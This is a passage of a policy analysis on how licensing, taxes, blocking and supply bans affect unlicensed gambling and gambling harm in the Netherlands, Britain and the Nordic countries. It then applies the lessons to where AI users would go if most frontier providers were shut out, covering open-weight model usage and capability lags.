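Licensed companies reported revenue of about 1.2 billion euros in 2025. Ksa has published three different estimates of their market share. The first row below gives Ksa's own forecast of unlicensed revenue, and the other two rows follow from the licensed share.

| Published | Licensed share of online revenue in 2025 | Unlicensed revenue in 2025 |
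|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 51 percent (January to April) | €1.2 billion |
| Spring 2026 | 56 percent in the first half, 53 in the second | about €1.0 billion |
| October 2026 | 59 percent | about €0.8 billion |

Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa) made the first estimate as part of its initial study of the tax. It later cut its estimate of unlicensed revenue for the same year by about a third, while the licensed revenue figure stayed the same. Ksa keeps adjusting its method as it gets new data. In *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026*, for example, it removed three illegal operators from its count of Google searches. With them included, the illegal market appeared to quadruple within months and then halve. Ksa suspects they inflated their own search numbers. Removing them was reasonable, but the estimate now leaves out any real customers they have, and they presumably have some.

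The two latest estimates also disagree about the trend. In the spring, Ksa described a slow, years-long decline in the licensed share, which Ksa and the ministry note began before the first tax rise. Ksa's figures imply that unlicensed revenue grew by about 60 million euros between the first and second halves of 2025, while licensed revenue was flat. The October figures, as Evans reports them, show the licensed share rising from 54 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Since licensed revenue fell between those years, unlicensed revenue must have fallen by roughly a third, from about 1.25 billion euros. If that is right, the limits and the tax caused no visible net shift to illegal sites. The minister who sent the October report to parliament nevertheless described the overall picture as unchanged, according to 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan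 kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026).

Any shift to unlicensed sites barely shows in the number of players. In its annual report for 2025, Kansspelautoriteit (2026) estimated that the share of players who gambled only on legal sites was stable at about 94 percent, while the legal share of revenue fell slightly. That would fit a loss of heavy spenders, whom the limits affected most. Accounts losing more than 1,000 euros a month brought in 74 percent of licensed revenue before the limits and only 15 percent in late 2025.

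In its *Toezichtagenda 2026* (2026), the regulator Ksa wants at least 90 percent of players to keep using legal providers, which by its own estimate they already do. It also wants illegal companies to earn less from Dutch players. This second aim is harder to meet and to check, since Ksa's estimate of those earnings has changed by hundreds of millions of euros in a little over a year.

Some of the money that the limits displaced stayed in the legal market, because the limits apply to each account and a player can hold accounts with all 27 trading companies. The average player used 2.8 legal sites in the second half of 2024 and 3.2 a year later, and Ksa suspects that some people open more accounts to get round the limits. The average loss per player still fell from 160 euros a month in early 2024 to 124 in late 2025, though it rose by 6 percent in the last half-year. A monopoly has a real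 advantage here because one provider can apply a single limit to each person, while competing providers have to share data to do the same, as Dutch companies already do for self-exclusion.

### Britain's higher duty

Britain raised its duty on online casino games from 21 to 40 percent of gross gambling revenue in April 2026. If a site that keeps 5 pounds of every 100 staked passed on the whole increase, it would have to keep 6.58 pounds, so its players would lose 32 percent more per pound staked. The same calculation gives 12 percent for the two Dutch rises combined. The weak signs of a tax effect in the Netherlands therefore don't show that the larger British rise is harmless. The actual price increase in Britain is probably smaller than 32 percent, since operators can accept lower profits or spend less on advertising.

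Evans (2026) reports in *Growth in UK offshore online market linked to tax hike, report finds* that H2 expects the higher duty to expand the offshore market. H2 estimates that offshore sites took about 200 million pounds from British players in 2019 and 685 million in 2025, with much of the increase after 2023. But the duty stayed at 21 percent throughout those years. If H2's estimates are correct, something else caused the growth, which could continue whatever the effect of the tax.

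H2's estimate depends on an assumption that outsiders cannot easily check. H2 counts visits to offshore sites, adjusts for time spent and for people who leave at once, and then applies a "spend coefficient" because it believes offshore brands attract customers who spend more. ATG uses a multiplier of 10 or 20 in Sweden for the same purpose. Doubling the coefficient would double the estimated size of the offshore market.

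The Betting and Gaming Council, which opposed higher taxes on its members, publishes H2's analysis on its website. The analysis may still be right, but the Gambling Commission has not published its own estimate for comparison. When the 2026 figures come out, H2 will be judging its own forecast. Tax receipts will offer a partial check. If they fall well short of the government's plans, the industry will probably blame the black market, but the Dutch experience shows that receipts can fall short for several other reasons, including people gambling less.

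### What players are looking for

In Sweden, the people most likely to use unlicensed sites are those who have excluded themselves or been suspended from licensed ones, according to SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives*. Other players told the regulator that they had a better chance of winning on unlicensed sites, or wanted games they couldn't find on the Swedish market. Six percent mentioned skin betting.

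Legal sites must turn away people who have excluded themselves, and some of those people still want to gamble. The Dutch self-exclusion register listed 111,534 people at the end of January 2026, about one for every seven people who had played on legal sites in the previous half-year. Most of them presumably want to stop. But if only a tenth used illegal sites in a given month, they would make up more than a fifth of the roughly 50,000 people who use those sites each month. A government could remove this reason for using illegal sites only by abolishing the register, which would bring people back to legal sites when they most need to stay away. Some leakage is therefore a by-product of a protection that works for others, and a channelisation rate of 100 percent would be a poor target.

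Players who believe unlicensed sites offer better odds are sometimes right. An unlicensed site that pays no gambling tax can return more of the stakes and still make a profit, and it can offer bonuses that Swedish or Dutch rules forbid. A better payout rate may not save players money, because those who lose more slowly may play for longer. The advertised odds also don't reflect the risk that an offshore site refuses to pay out winnings, in which case the player has little recourse.

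Easy access, a recognisable name and a wide choice of games may matter more to players than whether a site is legal, according to *Between offshore competition and a duopoly* (Nikkinen, Pihkala and Marionneau, 2023). The paper's main example is Paf, a gambling company from Åland, a self-governing group of Finnish islands. Paf holds the monopoly there, has licences in Sweden, Spain and Latvia, and serves mainland Finland without a licence. Mainland customers accounted for 85 million of its 135 million euros in sales in 2021. Many of them probably don't think of a company based in their own country as offshore. *Strengthening channeling policy* (Järvinen-Tassopoulos, Marionneau and Egerer, 2024) adds that players may struggle to tell licensed sites from unlicensed ones when both use their language.

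Unlicensed sites also have a larger share of online casino games than of betting in Sweden. One likely explanation is that deposit limits and self-exclusion affect casino players more, because they lose money faster and more of them develop gambling problems. Players in the Netherlands lose an average of 18 euros an hour on online slot machines and spend about twice as long on them each month as on other casino games. Leakage is therefore concentrated in the products that regulators worry about most, and an average across the whole market understates leakage in those products.

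### Which enforcement tools work?

Governments use blocking, blacklists, public information and fines to make unlicensed sites less attractive. Järvinen-Tassopoulos and colleagues write that in most countries these measures have been only modestly effective. Two of them, Michael Egerer and Virve Marionneau, reviewed the research on blocking measures in 2023. A change in the market can rarely be credited to one measure, because governments usually introduce several together or alongside a new licensing system.

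Under payment blocking, a regulator gives banks a list of gambling companies or accounts, and the banks must refuse payments to and from them. Norway restricted such payments in 2010, and its regulator began using blocklists in 2017. The legal share of Norwegian online gambling has risen since 2010, which is consistent with payment blocking having a real but gradual effect.

Yet few Norwegian players report that a bank has ever blocked one of their payments. This could mean that the blocks rarely stop anyone and that the monopoly's new casino games caused most of the gain. The blocks could also have made Norway too troublesome for foreign companies, so that players who might have met a block found no site to pay. And surveys tend to miss people who gave up gambling on foreign sites after a payment failed. The low number is a reason to doubt that inconvenience to players explains the gain,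 but it is weak evidence about the effect on companies.

The evidence from Finland is less encouraging. Its payment blocks started in 2023, but the head of Veikkaus estimated that about half of gambling volume was still outside the official system in 2024. One year is a short trial, however, and Finland did not also block websites.

**Website blocking.** A regulator can ask the company that hosts a site to take it down, which removes it for everyone but needs the cooperation of a host that is often abroad. It can also order domestic internet providers to stop their customers from reaching the site, which needs only domestic companies. Järvinen-Tassopoulos and colleagues report that gambling regulators in more than half of the countries in the European Economic Area use website blocking, but there is much less evidence about its effect.

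Denmark blocks unlicensed gambling sites, and its estimate of visits to them has fallen steeply since 2017. But blocking may not explain the whole fall, because Denmark also widened its licensed market in 2018, and a blocked site may reappear under a name that the regulator isn't yet counting. Blocking probably works best where a legal alternative is available, because casual players can easily switch to it. It probably works least well on people whom the legal sites have barred.

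**Advertising bans.** In 2021, Norway closed a large gap in its advertising ban by acting against gambling advertisements on television channels that broadcast from abroad to Norwegian viewers. Unlicensed revenue fell after that year, which is consistent with fewer people starting to gamble on foreign sites. But the pandemic and Norway's other measures overlapped with the ban, so the fall is at most suggestive evidence that the ban worked.

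Finland's dealings with Paf show how hard such a ban can be to enforce. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 2005 for advertising on the mainland in newspapers and flyers. The police investigated it again, but the deputy prosecutor general dropped the matter in 2016, reasoning that Paf's marketing would have had to be more aggressive to justify a case. In Sweden, BOS, the trade association for online gambling companies, wants the government to strengthen the country's ban on promoting unlicensed sites and complains that ministers have not acted on proposals they have already examined.

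Restrictions on legal advertising can make it harder to draw players to licensed sites. The Netherlands banned untargeted advertising for online gambling in July 2023, then sponsorship of programmes and events in 2024 and of sports clubs in 2025. If players choose sites they have heard of, these bans weaken one of the few advantages that licensed companies have. But the bans also mean that people who don't gamble see fewer gambling ads, so the legal share of gambling can fall after a ban even if total gambling falls too.

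These measures work best on companies with something to lose. A company with licences in several European countries, a stock market listing or a bank that wants to stay out of trouble will often leave when a regulator insists. A site run from a jurisdiction with few rules can stay, so the players who still go abroad find worse sites. Enforcement like Norway's can therefore lower the diversion share while raising the relative harm. Whether total harm falls depends on how many players stop gambling or return to licensed sites, and the Norwegian figures don't show that.

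Most casino sites rent their games from specialist companies, so a government can require those companies to hold a licence and forbid them to supply illegal sites, as Sweden has done since July 2023. This is the closest equivalent in gambling regulation to the chip controls proposed for frontier AI, because it targets an input that many sellers share. A supplier that earns most of its money in regulated markets has a strong reason to comply.

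The effect is hard to see in the Swedish figures so far, partly because the regulator's list of illegal sites has grown so much since the rule began. Most of the suppliers the regulator asked could not trace their Swedish revenue, and a supplier that doesn't know where people play its games can't reliably keep them off illegal sites. The Dutch regulator is taking the same approach further in 2026 by pursuing every party that helps make illegal gambling possible. Its chairman, Michel Groothuizen, doubts that a national regulator can manage this alone and called for a European approach after a parliamentary debate in September (Driessen, 2026, *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*).

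A government can also let legal companies sell what players now buy elsewhere. Norway did this in 2014, when it allowed its monopoly to offer online casino games, and managers at Finland's monopoly, Veikkaus, wanted similar freedom. One Veikkaus executive complained to Järvinen-Tassopoulos and colleagues that gambling limits were of little use if Finns didn't play on the company's site.

Offering a broad range of legal products doesn't guarantee that players will use licensed sites. Dutch companies are allowed to offer slot machines, live casino tables, poker and sports betting, and they still lose about two-fifths of the market's revenue to unlicensed sites. Products that remain illegal also tend to be excluded for a reason. Legalising skin betting would bring in some Swedish players, but it would also license a form of gambling built around video games.

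New legal products can also attract people who would never have used foreign sites. A Finnish official responsible for preventing gambling harm asked interviewers what happens when Veikkaus "creates new consumption" and what people will do once they discover online slot machines. Norway's regulator still can't say how many of its monopoly's casino players came from foreign sites.

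## Did gambling harm fall where more play was legal?

Governments try to bring players back to licensed sites mainly because they expect them to come to less harm there. In the Nordic countries, harm has fallen only some of the time. Problem gambling fell in Norway and rose in Finland, although both kept their monopolies. In Sweden it stayed about the same while the legal share of online gambling almost doubled. In Denmark, where the legal share is about as high as Sweden's, milder gambling problems became much more common.

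### Problem gambling in four countries

The table uses national surveys that Karjalainen and colleagues collected. On the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling and a score of 1 to 7 as at-risk gambling.

| | Norway | Finland | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys compared | 2019 and 2022 | 2019 and 2023 | 2018 and 2021 | 2016 and 2021 |
| Problem gambling, percent of population | 1.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 | about 0.5, unchanged | 0.4 to 0.7 |
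| At-risk and problem gambling together, percent | 13 to 11 | 10 to 13 | about 4, unchanged | 5 to 10.9 |
| Legal share of online losses | rose to about 70 percent | fell to about half | rose from under half to about 87 percent | about 90 percent |

Norway's result is the most encouraging for supporters of a monopoly. The fall in problem gambling was statistically significant, and it followed stricter payment blocking and the 2021 ban on foreign companies' television advertising. The share of Norwegians who saw advertising for foreign gambling companies every day fell from 14 percent in 2019 to 6 percent in 2022. Science Norway, in *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*, connects the fall in problem gambling to the ban.

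But 2019 was an unusually bad year to start from. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) lists earlier Norwegian results for a score of 3 or more, which includes the more serious at-risk players. The share was 3.0 percent in 2013, 3.2 percent in 2015 and 4.5 percent in 2019. It was roughly 2.6 percent in 2022, so most of the improvement reversed a recent rise. That rise came after the monopoly had launched its own online casino and the regulator had begun listing companies for payment blocking. The researchers who ran the surveys suggested that riskier games and mobile gambling had caused it.

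The improvement may not have lasted either. The Norwegian government writes in its *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029* that later figures from the monopoly, Norsk Tipping, show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men. The 2022 survey is still the latest for the whole population.

Finland had the opposite result. Losses per adult fell by about a quarter between the late 2010s and 2023, while problem gambling nearly doubled. Leakage to foreign sites alone can't explain an increase this large, even if heavy players moved there and came to more harm. When legal losses are falling, total harm in the break-even calculation can't grow faster than unlicensed losses, however high the relative harm (r) is. Unlicensed losses would therefore have had to almost double in four years, but Marionneau and colleagues attribute Finland's falling legal share mostly to the shrinking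 legal market.

Something else must have contributed. Losses may have become concentrated among fewer people, or the pandemic may have left gamblers less able to absorb them. But the pandemic also affected Norway, where problem gambling fell. Karjalainen and colleagues conclude that Norway's measures against foreign sites seem to have prevented more harm than Finland's measures, which mostly tightened the rules on legal play. The comparison covers two countries with two surveys in each, so this conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

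Sweden's flat result is weak evidence for licensing, because the survey was too small to detect the expected effects. It is often taken as good news because total gambling probably grew after the 2019 reform and problem gambling did not. By the rough figures given earlier, the reform turned 70 kronor of legal losses and 30 of unlicensed losses into 98 and 12. If a krona lost does the same harm on either kind of site, harm rose by 10 percent. If it does three times as much harm on an unlicensed site, harm fell from 160 units to 134, or by 16 percent. The public health agency invited about 26,000 people to take part in 2021. Even if 10,000 had replied, 0.5 percent of them would be 50 people, and chance alone could change that number by a quarter, so the surveys can't show whether the reform slightly increased harm or reduced it.

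In Denmark, which opened its gambling market in 2012, the share of adults with any sign of a gambling problem doubled between 2016 and 2021. Problem gambling itself rose from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant. A comparison of 2005 with 2016, using a different questionnaire, found only a small and insignificant rise. The later rise is hard to attribute to the reform because online gambling would probably have grown anyway. The reform may still have contributed, since gambling problems can take years to develop and Denmark added horse racing and bingo to its licensing system in 2018. Different organisations ran the 2016 and 2021 surveys, so part of the increase may come from a change in method.

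In interviews, young Danes said it was harder to gamble while underage after the reform, but they also noticed more gambling on offer and more advertising for it.

### What the surveys can and cannot compare

In the table's latest figures, Finland has the lowest legal share and the most problem gambling, while Sweden has a very high legal share and the least. This seems to support channelisation, but the comparison is unreliable because the questionnaires and survey methods differ. In the Danish survey of 2016, the same people answered two questionnaires, and 3.2 percent scored at least one point on NODS, while about 5 percent scored at least one on the index used in the table.

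Sweden's figure for at-risk and problem gambling is about a third of its neighbours', yet Swedish helplines receive about as many calls per head as theirs. Sweden's survey used telephone interviews and paper forms in 2015, added a web form in 2018 and dropped the telephone interviews in 2021. People may admit less to an interviewer than on a web form. Those with the most serious problems are the least likely to answer any survey.

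Figures from help services are also flawed. Sweden's helpline offers an online self-test, and the share of test-takers who scored 8 or more fell from at least 70 percent before the reform to about half afterwards. But the number of people taking the test grew from under 1,000 in 2015 to nearly 12,000 in 2023, so the number of high scorers rose from a few hundred to more than 5,000. More people who were worried but less seriously affected had found the test, and neither the share nor the number of high scorers measures how common problem gambling is.

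Karjalainen and colleagues compared revenue across the reforms but could not do the same for harm, because no country has a long enough series of comparable surveys.

### Newer evidence from Sweden and Norway

Sweden has not surveyed adults about gambling since 2021, and the government has not asked the public health agency to repeat the study, according to *Statens arbete mot problem med spel om pengar* (Riksrevisionen, 2026). Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, concluded that the state's work against gambling problems is not effective. Parliament's goal is to reduce the harm, but about 40,000 people had severe problems in 2021, a share unchanged since 2015. The public health agency estimates that gambling problems cost Swedish society about 11.5 billion kronor a year.

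In a 2025 school survey, 10 percent of boys in the last year of compulsory school gambled in a risky way, as did 14 percent of boys two years older. Both shares had doubled since 2021. Licensed companies must refuse anyone under 18, so these boys were either getting past the age checks or gambling somewhere without them. The audit left out market regulation and unlicensed sites, so it can't show whether licensing contributed to the increase. The Swedish government largely accepted the audit's findings in May 2026.

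In Norway, *Ungdomsundersøkelse om penge og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2025* (Pallesen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 9,000 children aged 12 to 17 and found that 7.1 percent met the criteria for gambling problems, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Video games*. The Swedish and Norwegian figures use different age groups and measures, so they don't show which country has the larger problem, but they make it unlikely that a monopoly alone keeps minors from harm.

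### When Norway removed its slot machines

The best evidence that restricting supply can reduce harm comes from Norway, which removed all its slot machines. In 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 of them in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. By 2005 the machines accounted for 45 percent of Norwegians' gambling losses. The government decided to give Norsk Tipping the sole right to run them, and the private companies sued and lost in Norway's Supreme Court. The government banned banknotes in the machines in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later.

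Norsk Tipping brought in replacements mainly from 2009, with only about a fifth as many machines as before. Players needed a personal card, which enforced a maximum loss. The new machines also had compulsory breaks, lower bets and lower prizes, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Electronic gaming machines lessons from Norway*. For well over a year before most of the replacements arrived, people who liked slot machines had almost no legal place to play them outside bingo halls.

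Engebø and colleagues report that Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner gambling in 2005 and 7.9 billion in 2008, a drop of a third. Slot machines took about 5.3 billion of the 2005 losses and other games about 6.4 billion. Losses on the other games therefore rose by 1.5 billion, equal to 28 percent of the lost slot revenue. This is an upper limit on how much slot money moved to other legal games, since they would probably have grown a little anyway.

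Measured by stakes instead of losses, other games replaced a smaller share of slot play, only about 16 percent. The research institute SINTEF reports in *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban* that stakes totaled 42.4 billion kroner in 2005, including 27.8 billion in slot machines, and 19.0 billion in 2008. These figures leave out foreign websites, and the loss figures may too.

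Surveys suggest that few people moved to those sites. Engebø and colleagues combined telephone surveys of 2,000 people a year from 2005 to 2018. In the surveys up to 2007, about 18.7 percent of people had played slot machines in the previous year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2008 to 2013. The share who gambled on foreign websites rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, and the share who played in bingo halls rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Even if the ban caused both increases, together they equal only 7 percent of the drop in slot players.

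This study counts people rather than money, however, so it could miss a few heavy players moving large sums elsewhere. It also has no comparison country, and only about a tenth of the people callers tried to reach in June 2010 took part. Engebø works for the Norwegian gambling regulator, which gives him an interest in the result, though the drop in slot play is far too large to depend on his research choices.

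### Did the removal reduce harm?

Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a drop about twice as steep as the drop in losses. The share of people scoring 3 or more on the problem gambling index fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 4.3 in 2007 and 3.6 in 2008, then rose to 4.4 in 2010. Teenagers' gambling also fell. The number of calls probably exaggerates the improvement, because people also call more when gambling is in the news, and the slot machines were controversial in 2005.

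Studies that followed the same people are more persuasive. In *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers*, Lund (2009) questioned 1,293 slot machine (EGM) players before and after the removal and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards.

SINTEF's evidence is less favourable. Its two population surveys put problem gambling at 0.7 percent in 2007, shortly before the removal, and 0.8 percent in 2008. Because the surveys were small, only a halving or doubling would have been statistically significant, so they can't show whether there was a moderate fall. SINTEF then interviewed 29 people who described themselves as having, or having had, a gambling problem, 22 of whom had played slot machines. Of those 22, five had quit before the removal, nine stopped or cut back sharply because of it, and eight gambled as much as before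 or more, having moved to online slot machines, online poker, bingo or bingo machines.

SINTEF recruited these people through newspaper advertisements, which may have attracted more people who were still struggling. Even so, the interviews fit the earlier warning about averages. The diversion share seems to have been small for slot players as a whole but perhaps close to half for those with serious problems. The ban also helped many people with serious problems, and those who stopped told SINTEF they had more money and more time for family and friends.

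Researchers at the Bergen Clinics Foundation interviewed 99 people in treatment for gambling addiction, according to Science Norway. Most patients had played slot machines before the ban, but only a third had afterwards. The clinics had few patients for a while, and then different kinds of gamblers arrived.

Engebø and colleagues explain the overall improvement with the total consumption model, first developed for alcohol. It predicts that the number of people who gamble harmfully rises and falls with the total amount of gambling. When Britain introduced a national lottery, average spending on gambling doubled and the share of households spending excessively quadrupled. Norway's experience after 2007 also fits the model, but Finland's after 2019 does not, since problem gambling rose there as total losses fell. A government therefore can't assume that a cut in total gambling will reduce harm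 no matter which players cut back.

Norway also removed its machines before most people had smartphones. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of Norwegian gamblers who gambled on a mobile phone rose from 17 to 49 percent, so a similar ban today could send more people to foreign casinos. But some evidence, including the Finnish study described earlier, suggests this need not happen. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* summarises research showing that in many places, cuts in gambling at physical venues did not increase online gambling. It also reports that removing machines completely had the strongest effect on total gambling.

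Governments have rarely removed a form of gambling. The Norwegian researcher Ingeborg Rossow told the Nordic Welfare Centre that she knew of only four cases that researchers had studied. All the Norwegian evidence also concerns a physical product, which officials could find and carry away.

### How harmful are unlicensed sites?

The case for bringing players back depends on r. Surveys find more gambling problems among people who use unlicensed sites, but people who already have problems may prefer those sites, and that alone can produce a very large difference.

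Suppose 105,000 people gamble online and 3,000 of them have a gambling problem. Suppose unlicensed sites are as harmful as legal ones, so r is 1. If 1,000 of the people with problems and 4,000 of the others use unlicensed sites, 20 percent of the unlicensed players have a problem, compared with 2 percent of the 100,000 who use legal sites. A survey would show a tenfold difference in the rate of gambling problems even though moving to an unlicensed site harms nobody.

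The rules on legal sites make this kind of sorting likely, because self-exclusion and deposit limits mostly affect people who gamble heavily or have gambling problems. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) compared the systems in seven countries and states and concluded that self-exclusion may help individuals but seems unable to reduce harm much across a whole population. The better a register works, the larger the share of remaining players on unlicensed sites who will be people barred from legal ones.

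These players also spend more. The break-even condition depends on the harm per euro lost, but surveys count people with problems. The Dutch figures, which are uncertain, imply a ninefold difference in losses per player. If that held in the example, the tenfold difference in problems per player would shrink to a factor of about 1.1 (10 / 9) per euro lost.

Researchers can also underestimate r. Someone who develops a problem on an unlicensed site and then returns to a legal one will count as a legal player with a problem. A person who loses everything may stop gambling and drop out of the comparison. Unlicensed sites may cause harms that the nine questions don't cover, such as refusing to pay out winnings. Without unlicensed casinos, a person who has excluded himself from every legal site would not gamble at all, so everything he loses at one is extra harm.

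Researchers could get a better estimate by following people who had to switch sites for reasons unrelated to their own gambling. When a licensed company closes, for example, some of its customers will go to other legal sites and others to sites abroad. Researchers could compare how the two groups' losses and debts changed, although the customers would still have chosen where to go. A cleaner test would need a closure that left only some customers with a legal alternative.

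A Norwegian panel study came close to testing this by surveying 5,809 people in 2013 and again in 2015, after the monopoly had opened its online casino. Few of them had played online casino games or bingo in 2013. By 2015, half of those players had stopped, and half of those still playing were using the new legal games. This suggests that some players switched, but the group was too small to show how much harm switching prevented.

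So r is plausibly above 1, because unlicensed sites don't have to apply deposit limits or check a self-exclusion register, but the surveys don't show how far above. A high rate of problems among people who choose illegal play isn't enough to show that it is several times as harmful as legal play.

### A state that earns from gambling

A state monopoly can refuse to sell a harmful product or cap every customer's losses. An employee of Norsk Tipping told WSHU (2025), an American public radio station, that state ownership lets the company focus on preventing problem gambling. But the state loses income when the company prevents problem gambling.

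This conflict was acute in Finland. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority (FCCA, 2021) described the country's gambling monopoly as the most comprehensive in the world. Yet Finns' losses per resident were the fourth highest, and in 2019 they lost 1.7 billion euros to Veikkaus, the monopoly company. The FCCA concluded that the government had not done enough to steer Veikkaus towards reducing harm, though its steering had recently improved. Many of the people who lost the most probably had fairly low incomes.

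The FCCA blamed part of this on Veikkaus's profits going directly to good causes, which made the recipients' funding depend on how much Finns lost. According to Kraus and colleagues, gambling provided about 60 percent of public support for culture in Finland and 80 percent for sport. Serious efforts to reduce harm, the purpose that justified the company's monopoly, would therefore have cut these organisations' funding.

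The authority proposed paying the profits into the state budget, so that theatres and sports clubs would no longer have a stake in gambling losses. It also wanted to move responsibility for the company from the prime minister's office to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, which already oversaw the state alcohol monopoly. These changes would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the state would still lose revenue if people gambled less.

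EU law tries to restrain the same conflict. Besides the limits in the *Carmen Media* ruling, described earlier, a member state may keep a gambling monopoly only if the monopoly effectively prevents and reduces harm. According to Kraus and colleagues, the European Commission rejected raising money for good causes as a justification and demanded proof that governments meant to prevent gambling problems. Finland, Norway and Sweden responded by putting more emphasis on responsible gambling. This allowed them to keep their monopolies and extend them to the internet, where the monopoly companies began selling riskier games.

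A government that licenses gambling companies still faces the conflict, because it taxes them. Karjalainen and colleagues put the state's yearly income from gambling at about 600 million euros in Finland and Sweden, 650 million in Denmark and 700 million in Norway, where the money goes to good causes. The Danish state takes about 45 percent of what people lose, and the Swedish state takes 22 percent. In Norway, about half of all losses went to good causes in 2022.

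Private companies also have an interest in sales, and they appeal to the state's interest to win licences. For *Gambling Industry Strategies to Influence the Reform of State Online Monopolies*, Sama and Hiilamo (2024) interviewed 18 experts in Sweden and Finland. They found that the industry in Sweden lobbied members of parliament and argued that licensing would bring in tax from companies that were paying none. Sama and Hiilamo also count state monopolies, and the good causes that depend on them, among the groups with an interest in gambling revenue.

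Governments have sometimes restricted gambling despite their financial interest in it. Finland cut the number of Veikkaus's slot machines even though the state lost income. Norway's removal of slot machines served both its commercial interest and its wish to reduce harm, because private companies owned the old machines and the state's own company ran the new ones.

Kraus and colleagues cite a literature review which found that monopolies do somewhat better than licensing systems at preventing problem gambling. According to the review, the availability of games, the amount of preventive work and a well-funded independent regulator probably matter more than the choice of system. It also seems to matter whether a finance ministry or a health ministry is in charge of the monopoly.

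## Where would users go if most AI providers were shut out?

If the United States closed every frontier developer but one, customers of the closed companies could move to the remaining one, give up AI for some of their work, or turn to unlicensed sources. These would include open-weight models, foreign companies' services and resold access to the licensed model. Employees could use any of these at work without telling their employer. Open-weight models would probably matter most, because many developers already prefer them while every American provider is still available.

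### Who uses open-weight models now

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from dozens of companies through one API. It measures use in tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of the marketplace's tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026.

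Closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. A channelisation rate for AI would therefore depend on the unit of measurement, as the Dutch gambling rate does. If only closed models were licensed, the licensed share of this marketplace would be 22 percent by tokens and about 74 percent by spending. These shares imply that customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models, since (74 / 22) / (26 / 78) is about 10. Customers who pay that much more presumably need the better model, and they would probably stay with the licensed company if its product matched the one they had lost.

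Much of the growth in open-weight use comes from agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. At each step, an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request, so a small difference in price adds up quickly. In early January, agents' owners paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens, while human users paid 82 cents. By November, agents' owners paid 12 cents and human users paid 41 cents.

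Switching is also easy. A developer on a marketplace like this one can change models and keep the same account, while a gambler who changes sites has to open an account and deposit money.

These figures almost certainly overstate open-weight use across the economy. OpenRouter acknowledges that it isn't the whole market, and its customers have chosen a service built for comparing models and prices. The data excludes, for example, a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic or a student who pays for ChatGPT.

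Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November came from China and handled 111 of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens. American models do better where customers spend more. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article for a Chinese state outlet, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on writing software, the largest category. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 10.1 percent.

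Chinese models don't have to run in China. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks do this. Competition among these hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. According to the paper, this is the main reason Chinese models are winning. This hosting also means American law can already reach many of the companies that supply Chinese models to Americans.

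### How far behind the open models are

The capability gap determines how much a user gives up by leaving the licensed provider. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured this gap in days. He counted back from the day each open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on a common scale.

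On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

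| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days (177 for American models) |
| Combined index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests (the same analysis) | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the ability of open models relative to closed ones. Any developer can tune a model for questions they have seen, and the questions can also end up in its training data by accident, but open models seem to gain more from this. Someone who moves to an open model for work unlike any published test may therefore lose more than 93 days of progress.

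Part of the variation comes from when the gap is measured, since it is always near its smallest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

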